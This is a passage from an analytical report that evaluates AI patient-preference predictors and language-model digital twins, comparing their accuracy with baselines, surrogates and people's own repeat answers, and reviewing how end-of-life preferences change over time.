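A better predictor would correct only some of these errors. If Ana's sister wrongly thinks that Ana would accept the ventilator, an accurate prediction might change her mind. But if she already knows that Ana would refuse and can't bring herself to let Ana die, a more accurate prediction will give her no new information.

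### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed an early form of the patient preference predictor that Howard and colleagues later described to surrogates. Clinicians would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, sex and education, and the algorithm would show what similar people want. The researchers did not yet have the data for this, so they tested a much cruder version that used only the patient's medical situation.

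Surveys suggested that most Americans regard permanent loss of the ability to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. In one survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many would accept life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of an acceptable outcome. So the rule predicted that a patient would want treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it.

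The researchers then compared the rule with surrogates on scenarios from the earlier studies. They used those that the rule could handle and that reported both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted treatment. The rule matched patients' choices 78.5% of the time, and surrogates did so 78.4% of the time. Both scores exceeded the overall 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many involved the patient's current health or a familiar condition such as a coma.

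The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, so its accuracy there is the share of patients who gave that answer. Always choosing the most common answer would have been at least as accurate. The surrogates therefore did not beat that baseline on these scenarios.

The relatives may still have known something about the individual patients. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 78 would refuse a treatment and 22 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 78 times. Relatives could also be right 78 times by correctly identifying 67 of the patients who would refuse and 11 of those who would want treatment. They would then have predicted "wants it" for 22 patients and been right about 11, so a patient whose relative predicted a yes would have a 50% chance of wanting the treatment, compared with 22% for patients in general. An algorithm that took the relative's opinion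 into account might therefore do better than either alone. The two overall accuracy percentages don't measure how much of this knowledge relatives had.

The rule's mistakes also all fall on the same people. If Ana is among the minority who would want to be kept alive in a coma, the rule gets her choice wrong, even though its overall accuracy is 78.5%.

The rule is awkward to apply to Ana's stroke in any case. Most of the scenarios did not give the chance of recovery as a number, so for those the researchers had the rule predict refusal if the outlook was described negatively and acceptance if it was described positively. This verbal version predicts that Ana would refuse the ventilator if her doctors say she has a poor chance of communicating again, while the numerical version predicts that she would accept it if they say the chance is 5%, even though both could describe the same prognosis.

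### Models trained on survey answers

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues report building the first working predictor with machine learning. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used the kind of data likely to be in an electronic health record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

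All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best result was 70.6%. The researchers used fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the models on four, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. Each test therefore used people whose answers were not in the training data.

The obvious baseline is to predict that everyone wants resuscitation, which would probably have been right for around 60% of people. In the same Swiss survey, 58.6% of the 1,430 adults aged 58 and over described in *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* wanted it, as did 63.3% of the people with partners whom Meier and colleagues studied, though neither group is exactly the one the models were tested on. On those figures, the best model avoided between a fifth and just under a third of the baseline's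 errors. It captured some of the differences between people, but would still be wrong about nearly three in ten. It also predicted the answer to only one question, whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped in their current health. The ventilator question is about living with severe damage, and many people who want resuscitation would refuse the ventilator.

General-purpose language models have reached similar scores. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, some of the choices people had made between hypothetical treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In an experiment with different numbers of sample choices, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then leveled off. But *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* warns that accuracy of about 70% came from data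 in which people's preferences were very similar, so the model may have learned little more than what people usually want.

### Fifteen people train a proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), researchers in Singapore had people try an AI proxy for their own medical decisions. Fifteen adults aged 41 to 68 each attended one of four workshops and used ACPAgent, a prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which the patient's condition mostly got worse. In each scenario, they first decided whether they would want CPR. Then they saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave it feedback for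 the next round.

The researchers report that participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page at the National University of Singapore, gives the same figure for an early prototype. But participants said whether they agreed after reading the agent's argument. In nine of the 65 cases, the participant had just chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then agreed with the agent. The recommendation matched the participant's earlier choice in only 56 of the 75 decisions (75%).

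The participants may have learned something from those nine recommendations. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning helped participants reflect, and they were mainly studying how people would want to use such an agent. But the 86.7% counts everyone the agent persuaded as a correct prediction. Ana could not be persuaded of anything after her stroke, so the 75% is the relevant figure.

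The researchers published every choice, which makes it possible to compare the agent with a predictor that gives all 15 people the commonest answer in each scenario:

| Scenario | Wanted CPR | Commonest answer matched | Agent matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden but treatable illness | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, still fairly well | 8 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
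| Long dependency, nursing home, high costs | 6 of 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Weeks to live, family in disagreement | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| All five | 32 of 75 | 53 | 56 |

The agent was only three decisions ahead overall, and with 15 people that could easily be luck. The baseline also had a small advantage because it was calculated from the participants' own answers. In the two scenarios where people were most divided, the agent matched 24 choices against the baseline's 17, so what they told it about themselves may have helped. It lost most of that lead in the third scenario, where it recommended CPR to five of the 12 people who had refused it.

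### How a personalized predictor would work

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, set out a design for the personalized predictor that Annoni criticizes. They call it the P4, and it would be a digital twin for medical decisions. For Ana, the builder would start with a general language model and fine-tune it on text that she had written or that described her. The proposal lists several possible sources:

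- her emails and social media posts, her past treatment decisions, and transcripts of conversations with her doctors;
- her answers, while well, to questions about treatments she might need;
- her choices in games designed to reveal what she would trade for what, such as a longer life for less pain;
- what her sister and other people close to her say about her wishes, probably after she has lost capacity.

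The builder could also combine the two approaches by training the starting model on survey answers from the general population. To give medical information more weight, the builder could train the model on it more times than on, say, her shopping history.

After Ana's stroke, her doctors and her sister could use the model to predict which treatment she would choose, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision. She might care more about sparing her sister the responsibility than about getting exactly the treatment she preferred. The prediction would inform her sister, who would, at least at first, keep whatever legal authority she had.

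Earp and colleagues argued that this should work because language models can already infer other preferences, such as how a person will rate a film, but they admitted that going from film ratings to decisions about life and death is "no small leap". The leap looks larger given that, in tests on survey questions, digital twins built from hundreds of answers did worse than the average person's answer. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, they describe the Swiss predictor as a preliminary prototype of a similar kind, though it used different machine-learning methods. They had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

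### Whether data about other people are the wrong evidence

The personalized version was proposed partly because of an objection to the original idea. A population-based predictor might estimate that 80% of women of Ana's age and education would refuse the ventilator. Critics such as John and Sharadin argue that this is the wrong kind of evidence about her. The strongest version of the objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to John, is that a decision on Ana's behalf should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that she took into account herself, or would have. Ana might refuse a ventilator because a long illness would use up the money for Marko's rent, but not because she is 58 and went to university.

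This objection seems too strict as a claim about accuracy. If we know nothing about a patient except her condition, the fact that most people would refuse a treatment is a good reason to expect that she would too. Relatives rely on such facts all the time, often without noticing. The objection is stronger as a claim about which evidence should take priority. If Ana has said she would accept years on a ventilator for the chance of hearing Marko's voice, a statistic about other women should not outweigh her statement, however large the survey.

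People may also object to the method itself. Ana might not want anyone to predict her wishes from her demographic group or her old emails. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a predictor and which data it may use. Fewer people than expected might insist on a family decision. In research Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

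Their main answer to the objection is that a personalized model would draw on Ana's own words and choices. To some critics, who say this is not enough because a machine cannot appreciate her reasons, they reply that we don't demand this of people. If Ana's sister reports a recent conversation in which Ana said she would refuse the ventilator, nobody rejects the report just because her sister never understood why. That is true, but her sister would be passing on something Ana said. A model that infers a refusal from thousands of messages about other things has no such statement to pass on, so it matters more whether the model understands her.

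Marchegiani (2026) presents this point as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If Ana's records contain something that directly expresses her view of the decision, her sister and doctors should read it for themselves, because fine-tuning strips away who Ana was talking to, when she said it and whether she was joking. Marchegiani compares the result to a game of broken telephone. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns in its general training data. It is then a population-based predictor again, and a more misleading one, because it may sound like Ana.

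The second half of this argument is a serious problem for any builder. A reader can't tell from a fluent refusal in Ana's dry style whether it came from a message about her friend in hospital or from what people on the internet tend to write. That style could also make the refusal more persuasive to her sister.

The first half is less convincing, because evidence can fall between a direct statement and nothing relevant. Ana may never have mentioned ventilators, but over thirty years she may have turned down two operations, complained about a cousin's long decline, and written often about how much she would hate to depend on anyone. No single piece of this evidence shows what she would choose, but together they could make one choice more likely. Marchegiani counts as relevant only evidence that directly reflects a patient's own beliefs and commitments, and some of this would qualify. But a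 relative still has to decide how much each piece counts, and a model trained on many people's choices might do that better. Results so far for language models are not encouraging.

Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search Ana's records for passages close in meaning to the decision and quote them with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Her family and doctors would interpret them. The quotations would be much easier to check than a prediction, and their context would show if one was an old joke. But this leaves the final judgment to relatives, who often misjudge patients' wishes and tend to choose more treatment than they think the patient wants. Some relatives had already heard the patient discuss her wishes, and this did not make them more accurate.

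A builder can use both. An agent could show Ana's sister the passages it found, then separately the share of people in Ana's situation who want each option, and then its own estimate for Ana, with the passages that moved it away from that share. If no passages did, the two figures should be nearly the same, and her sister would know that the estimate wasn't specific to Ana.

### Asking healthy people about being ill

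Nearly all the percentages in this section come from people well enough to answer a survey, but the patients whose wishes matter most cannot answer one. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may answer differently than she would have before the illness, because it may have changed her.

So researchers compare predictions with what healthy people say they would want. But people may give the answer they think makes a good impression, or they may have the facts wrong. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) surveyed older adults in Switzerland and found that those who overestimated how many people survive CPR were more likely to want it. Some of them might change their minds if they knew the true rate. A predictor that matched their stated answers would be scored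 as correct even when those answers rested on a mistake, much as an agent that brought Railton's dehydrated traveler a glass of milk would have done exactly what he asked.

People's treatment wishes can also change over time, so even a well-informed answer may be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

Surveys may overstate relatives' accuracy too. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they have to absorb complicated medical facts while frightened and grieving. Fear and grief don't affect an algorithm, but in a real case somebody has to describe the patient's condition to it, and the crude rule's trouble with "a poor chance" and "5%" shows how much can depend on the description. Surveys test neither problem because their scenarios give everybody the same tidy facts.

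The best available tests still give relatives and algorithms the same carefully written scenarios and compare which comes closer to the patients' own answers. Earp and colleagues propose also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Shortly before they lose it, researchers would ask them what they want, make predictions using only earlier data, and ask again if they recover. Such a study would at least question people for whom the ventilator was a real prospect. If someone's answers before and after differed, the researchers would still have to decide which answer the predictor should have matched.

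## How well language models stand in for named individuals

A copy of a person is easier to check while the person is well and can answer the same questions. Researchers have compared thousands of people with such copies, called digital twins, which fill in surveys, play games for money, chat with friends and meet strangers. Twins built from long interviews predict people's survey answers much better than twins built from facts such as age, sex and politics, but they are no better at predicting what people do with real money. Making a twin sound like someone also does little to help it judge as that person would.

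### How to build a twin

A language model starts with no information about Ana. The simplest way to provide it is to put everything into the prompt, the text a model is given before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did this with transcripts of two-hour interviews. They gave the model a person's whole transcript, then a survey question, and had it answer as that person would.

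Ten years of messages usually won't fit into a prompt, so builders use retrieval. The system cuts the archive into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to each question, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Wellyanto and colleagues built a twin of their lead author from 434,085 messages he had sent or received. For each reply, the system fetched 50 passages and added them to his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Retrieval can miss evidence that doesn't resemble the question. When the bank asks about shares, a search of Ana's mail might find her two old sale orders and miss the message about Marko's rent, which never mentions shares.

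Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A builder can train it on Ana's messages, so that replies like hers become more probable, or on many people's answers, so that it learns to predict what someone will say from a description of them. A fine-tuned model doesn't need retrieved passages to answer, but nobody can look up which message an answer came from. Many systems combine fine-tuning with retrieval.

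### Twins of 1,052 Americans

The Stanford team behind the interview twins revised its study in November 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The data are from 2024, when 1,052 American adults each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with the participant's life story, and asked its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers background, work, religion and opinions, along with a personality questionnaire, and played games for money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

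The table shows the share of social survey questions on which each predictor matched the participants' answers. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much of the gap each predictor closed between the score from always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which participants matched their own answers.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
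| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

These results are good, especially compared with the Twin-2K-500 twins, which did worse than guessing the average answer. Twins that had only the survey data did about as well as those that had only the interview. The survey data left out the questions being predicted, so the twins could not look up the answers. The fine-tuned model was smaller than Opus 5.5, but it had the advantage of training on participants' answers to the survey it was predicting.

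Some of the accuracy comes from facts about people's lives rather than from their values. Park and colleagues estimate that participants directly answer about one survey question in ten during the interview, and say enough for the answer to be inferred for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interview twins did best on background, work, religion, class and well-being, while the survey twins did best on attitudes. A builder who wants to know whether a twin has learned Ana's priorities should therefore score questions about her values separately from questions about the facts of her life.

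A much shorter interview might be enough for many purposes. With a random 80% of each transcript removed, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk, the interview twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and they kept about three-quarters of their advantage over the demographic twins. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy even less, to 68.7%, so the twins were relying mainly on what people said rather than how they said it. But these are averages over a broad survey. If the missing 96 minutes contained everything Ana said about Marko, her twin could lose very little accuracy on the survey and still give the bank the wrong answer.

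### Where the 85% came from

The widely quoted claim that AI can copy people with 85% accuracy comes from the 2024 version of this study, which used GPT-4o. The interview twins matched 68.85% of participants' survey answers, and participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when they retook the survey. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 85%.

On the same scale, twins given only demographic facts scored 71%. The 2024 paper compared the twins with random guessing, which would get 27% of answers right, but not with always giving the most common answer. Based on the 2026 figures, this strategy has a normalized accuracy of about 75%.

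Critics also worried that the interviews might have overlapped with the survey. For the revision, the researchers checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question.

### Games with real money

Richer data did not help the Stanford twins predict choices in five games with real money. The games involved deciding how much of a sum to share with somebody else (the dictator game), trusting a partner, repaying trust, cooperating, and contributing to a common pot. With choices converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic twins, 0.28 for the interview twins, and 0.29 for the twins with interviews and surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

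The fine-tuned model had a lower error, 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. A single well-chosen guess can beat the average choice on this measure, so the lower error doesn't show that the model could tell people apart.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and which values they express, but may not show how those values affect choices when money or reputation is at stake. That seems plausible, since Ana could sincerely describe herself as a calm investor and still sell the next time prices fall. The twins also acted more like players interested only in earnings than real participants did. None of the games involved falling share prices, so they are weak evidence that Ana's agent would hold her fund when she would sell it. But her interview alone is a poor reason to trust the agent's prediction.

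### The Columbia mega-study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins on mostly new questions. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes in total. These included whether people would share a particular article and what they thought of algorithms that screen job applicants. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered for each person, with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

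Accuracy here gives partial credit for near misses. The correlation is across people, averaged over the outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given the full data were no more accurate than twins given demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The full data did improve the correlation, though. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Twins with full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. That ordering could help a company choose which customers to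 contact first, but it would be of little use to Ana, whose agent has to give her actual answer.

The panel's earlier answers apparently contained only limited information about the new outcomes, so the model was probably not the only problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard statistical method on other participants' answers to each new question. It had the same 500-odd answers as input and 650 people to learn from, but its correlation stayed below 0.29.

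The researchers describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- **Insufficient individuation** means that a twin stays too close to what the model would say with no information about the person. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping** means relying on a person's demographic group when the twin has more specific information about her.
- **Representation bias** is a difference in accuracy between groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
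- **Ideological bias** is a consistent lean in the answers. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- **Hyper-rationality** means that the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. They gave correct answers where people made mistakes, for example.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. To test for stereotyping, Peng and colleagues showed that the full twins' answers were closer to the demographic twins' answers than to the real people's. But the same model produced both sets of twins, so their answers would be alike in many ways even without stereotyping, and people's own answers contain noise that no twin could match. The lack of any gain in accuracy is better evidence of stereotyping. A narrower spread of answers can also be reasonable, because a predictor that is unsure about someone should guess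 nearer the middle.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Adding personal data to demographic facts raised accuracy by 12.4 percentage points at Stanford and by 0.2 at Columbia. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The Stanford survey covered the lives and opinions that people had just spent two hours describing, while many of the Columbia studies used unfamiliar material and experimental tasks. The personal data differed too. Someone's answers to part of a social survey are a good guide to their answers to the rest, but scores on personality and reasoning tests may be little help in predicting whether they will share an article.

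The results also look further apart because the studies used different measures. The Stanford survey counted a twin's answer as correct only if it matched the person's, and random guessing scored 27%. Columbia gave partial credit, and random guessing scored 63%, which left less room for a good twin to score above chance. The 2024 Stanford paper also reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them across questions rather than across people.

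The choice of model seems to matter less. Switching models did not improve the Columbia results. At Stanford, interview twins scored 68.85% with GPT-4o and 69.4% with the much newer Opus 5.5, though removing the 27 questions makes that comparison rough. Nobody has published a test of Opus 5.5 on the Columbia studies, so a newer model might still do better there.

The Stanford money games also support the explanation based on questions, because personal data stopped helping once the task moved away from what people had described. Ana's agent will probably do best on decisions close to something she has discussed with it, and a high score on those would be little evidence of how well it would decide about the ventilator.

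### Which distortions richer data reduced

Park and colleagues repeated several of the Columbia tests on their own participants. Interviews and surveys together reduced most of the distortions:

| Distortion | Twins with little information | Twins with interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | matched the person 61% of the time, and a twin with no information 75% | 73% and 64% |
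| Stereotyping | 15.6 points closer to the demographic prediction than to the person | 3.6 points closer to the person |
| Representation bias | accuracy gap of 6.9 points by education and 3.7 by income | 2.7 and 2.6 points |
| Ideological bias | very slight liberal lean | almost no lean |
| Hyper-rationality | choices closer than people's to the highest earnings | no improvement |

The stereotyping row compares the full twins with twins built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, while the other rows compare them with demographic twins. The test of ideological bias covered only liberal and conservative answers, so it doesn't show whether the twins' answers were still too favorable to technology. One accuracy gap, between people who attended religious services at different rates, grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

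These results suggest that stereotyping and poor individuation come partly from too little data, which a builder can fix by asking Ana more questions. Hyper-rationality seems to have another cause, since fine-tuning didn't remove it either and instead made the model too generous in the games. Three of the Stanford researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the study afterwards, so an independent replication would be valuable.

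### When more data produces a caricature

More personal data can also make a twin less like the person. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) modeled 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American presidential election. They had each agent reply to the same posts as the real user so they could compare the replies directly. The model received either only a score for the user's political leaning or the user's name, profile and 30 past posts.

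An agent based on DeepSeek wrote pro-Republican replies for Republican users about 45% of the time when it had only the score, and 95% of the time when it had their past posts. For users with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% with the posts. The posts helped the model identify which side people were on, but it portrayed many of them as more partisan than they were. Only the larger Gemini model came close to the users' real political behavior when it had their posts.

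The agents also overused signs of political identity. About 96% of the human replies contained no hashtag and 87% no emoji, while one company's models used them in about half of their replies. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in the real ones. About 5% of the human replies were toxic, meaning rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Agents given only a score rarely wrote such replies, but Gemini models given past posts wrote more of them than people did.

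Nudo and colleagues think that models learn during training to favor slogans and other striking words because these predict the surrounding text well, but they did not test this explanation. The selection of posts is a simpler cause that may have contributed. All 30 came from a collection about the election, so an agent had no information about the user's other interests. The researchers accept that a broader sample might have given different results.

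The Stanford data offer some support for that. Among real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 among demographic twins and 0.38 among twins with interviews and surveys. Both kinds of twins exaggerated how closely people's opinions follow their politics, but here more data reduced the exaggeration, perhaps because the interviews covered a whole life. If Ana's builder gives the agent 30 messages about Marko's troubles, it may decline every Saturday invitation on her behalf. A sample that included messages about her evenings out would be safer than a larger sample of messages about Marko's troubles.

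Posts can also carry too little information. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did adding more text. The models often answered as if people with very high or very low scores on a trait were average. When the researchers supplied the person's actual trait scores instead, GPT-4 could usually give suitable answers for traits such as extraversion, so its difficulty was in inferring those traits from the posts. These are old models, and newer ones may be better at this.

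### Sounding like someone

Wellyanto and colleagues tested voice with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, a target the interrogator knows and someone impersonating the target. They discuss an invented problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then says which player is the real target. When all three players were human friends, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds.

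The researchers then had their twin of the lead author play against his friends. In ten rounds, the twin and a human friend both claimed to be the author, and the interrogator chose the twin seven times. In another 20 rounds, the twin played against the author himself, and the interrogator chose the author 13 times. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from a coin toss (13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 43% to 82%). The game therefore does not show that the twin imitates him better than his friends do, or that people can't tell it from him. The author was also holding two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself.

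The players' comments are more informative than the scores. Several noticed that the twin exaggerated the author's habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. One noticed that it opened the chat with a favorite phrase that the author usually saves for the end. Another insulted the supposed author and got no reaction, but said the real one "would've pushed back". The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may have caused some of this. But an agent that has Ana's dry style and never objects to anything would negotiate poorly for her.

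Imitating someone is much harder when the judges know that person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven acquaintances of its volunteer and five strangers to rank possible replies. The acquaintances ranked his real replies first most often, while the strangers preferred some of the model's replies to the real ones. In *IMPersona* (2025), a similar test in which the judges also knew the person, the best system passed about 44% of the time. 404 Media reports an experiment in which 948 people in the UK found AI impersonations of speakers on a television debate more authentic than what the speakers had really said. A demonstration that impresses strangers is therefore weak evidence that a twin resembles the person it is modelled on.

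In one example from the Individual Turing Test, a model matched a volunteer's style but not his opinion. Asked whether he preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones. The model, which was fine-tuned on his messages, called it a tough question, said both had appeal, and asked for the other person's view. A version that could also look up stored memories said that small cities were too slow for him. Across all the questions, systems that combined fine-tuning with retrieval or memory did best, and the combination beat retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons. But Guo and colleagues asked judges how plausible each reply was, so a convincing opinion that the volunteer did not hold could still have scored well.

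### Judging as someone would

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) separates a twin's conversation from its judgment more directly. The study used recordings of video calls between strangers who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. It built twins of 710 people from each person's other calls and questionnaire answers. The twins then held their own first conversations in the same 355 pairs, and each twin rated its partner.

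The twins' ratings correlated at 0.28 with how much the real pair had liked each other. When the same model read the real conversation instead, the correlation was 0.32, which was not reliably higher. Replacing a pair's simulated conversation with another pair's eliminated the correlation, so the simulated conversations contained information about those two people. But a simple statistical formula that used only the questionnaires and people's past ratings of other partners had a correlation of 0.33.

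The twins were much worse at reproducing each person's own judgment. Even after reading the real conversation, they identified which of the two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Their ratings were also too low, averaging about 4.4 out of 7 when people's averaged 6.0. Telling a twin its owner's average past rating corrected this. But when the researchers gave it somebody else's average, its ratings no longer correlated with its owner's, because it was largely repeating the number rather than weighing it against the conversation.

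Two methods of making the twins sound more like their owners did not improve predictions in a test that the researchers had planned in advance. In a later, exploratory round, both made predictions clearly worse. Twins built with one method, fine-tuning, repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their calls, compared with 6% for the ordinary twins. The other method, which adjusts the model's internal activity for each person, predicted that person's speech no better than no adjustment. The study therefore shows that these attempts at imitation damaged the conversation, but it can't show what a really good imitation would do.

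A separate judging step was more promising. Ye and colleagues trained a small statistical model on other real calls to combine a twin's impressions, such as whether the call was enjoyable, with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual liking by 0.06 over the formula that used no twin. Without the twin's impressions, the gain was 0.02. The evidence is thin, because the main planned test of those impressions fell just short of statistical significance and each person had only one to three past ratings.

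Ana's agent could probably hold a useful first conversation with each person who wants to care for Marko. To predict whom she would choose, it would need to learn from her earlier choices rather than imitate her dry style more closely. But it would also learn her prejudice against foreign surnames from those choices.

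## When the person changes

A proxy always works from old data, so Ana's agent relies on what she said and did in earlier years, and she may want something different now. Preference drift is change in what a person prefers over time, whatever its cause. When Ana's answers change, the agent has to judge whether her preferences have really drifted. If they have, it must decide whether to follow her earlier preferences or her current ones, even though it may have helped cause the change.

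### How often people's wishes change

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have repeatedly asked the same patients about end-of-life care. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 of these studies, covering 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Researchers asked patients between two and seven times, and those who asked more often found more change. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Study length made no detectable difference.

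This pattern is strange if wishes drift steadily, because six years should allow more drift than six months. The measure probably explains part of it, since the reviewers counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once. Suppose Ana has a settled view about the ventilator but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, because she is tired or misreads the question. If researchers ask her twice, her answers have an 18% chance of differing. If they ask seven times, the chance that her answers will not all match is 52%. Although Ana's view never changed, her measured instability rises by an average of about seven percentage points per extra round, the same as in the review.

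Noise can't explain all of these changes, though, because some followed events in patients' lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment.

A Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), found far more stability. It followed 5,726 people who had written advance directives. Every 18 months for six years, participants reported whether they had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their views about the end of life. Each time, 97 to 98% of those who had been through such an event said their views were the same or stronger.

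The two results differ partly because of who took part. Only about 7% of Dutch people have an advance directive, and those who write one have probably thought harder about it than most. Over a third of the participants reported no illness. Van Wijmen and colleagues also asked people whether they had changed, instead of repeating the original question and comparing the answers. Someone who has forgotten her old answer may sincerely say she still agrees with it.

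There is some evidence that people are bad at predicting whether their preferences will change. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) questioned 82 frail older patients in London about their care preferences up to three times over 24 weeks, and interviewed some of them at length. Some interviewees expected their preferences to stay the same but later changed their questionnaire answers, while others expected to change and didn't.

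The patients' stability also depended on what the researchers asked. Patients rated the importance of six aims, including living longer, being comfortable and staying independent, on a scale from 0 to 4. Depending on the aim, between 61% and 86% of patients kept their rating within one point throughout. But when they had to choose the single most important aim, 82% changed their choice at least once. Someone who gives both comfort and independence a 4 can easily swap their order without caring less about either. This is a problem for an agent, because it needs the order when two things its principal cares about conflict. Ana might care about both Marko's rent and her own comfort until she dies, yet answer differently from month to month about which to put first.

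Researchers know much less about how people's values change than about how their treatment choices change. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 40 studies of how older people's wishes develop. Most tracked preferences about particular treatments, with little attention to what mattered most to the people.

### Telling noise from a changed way of deciding

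Some of the researchers who interviewed people about donated kidneys also tried to separate real change from noise in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 404 people took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they considered 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of children and their past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in different layouts so that participants would not recognize them.

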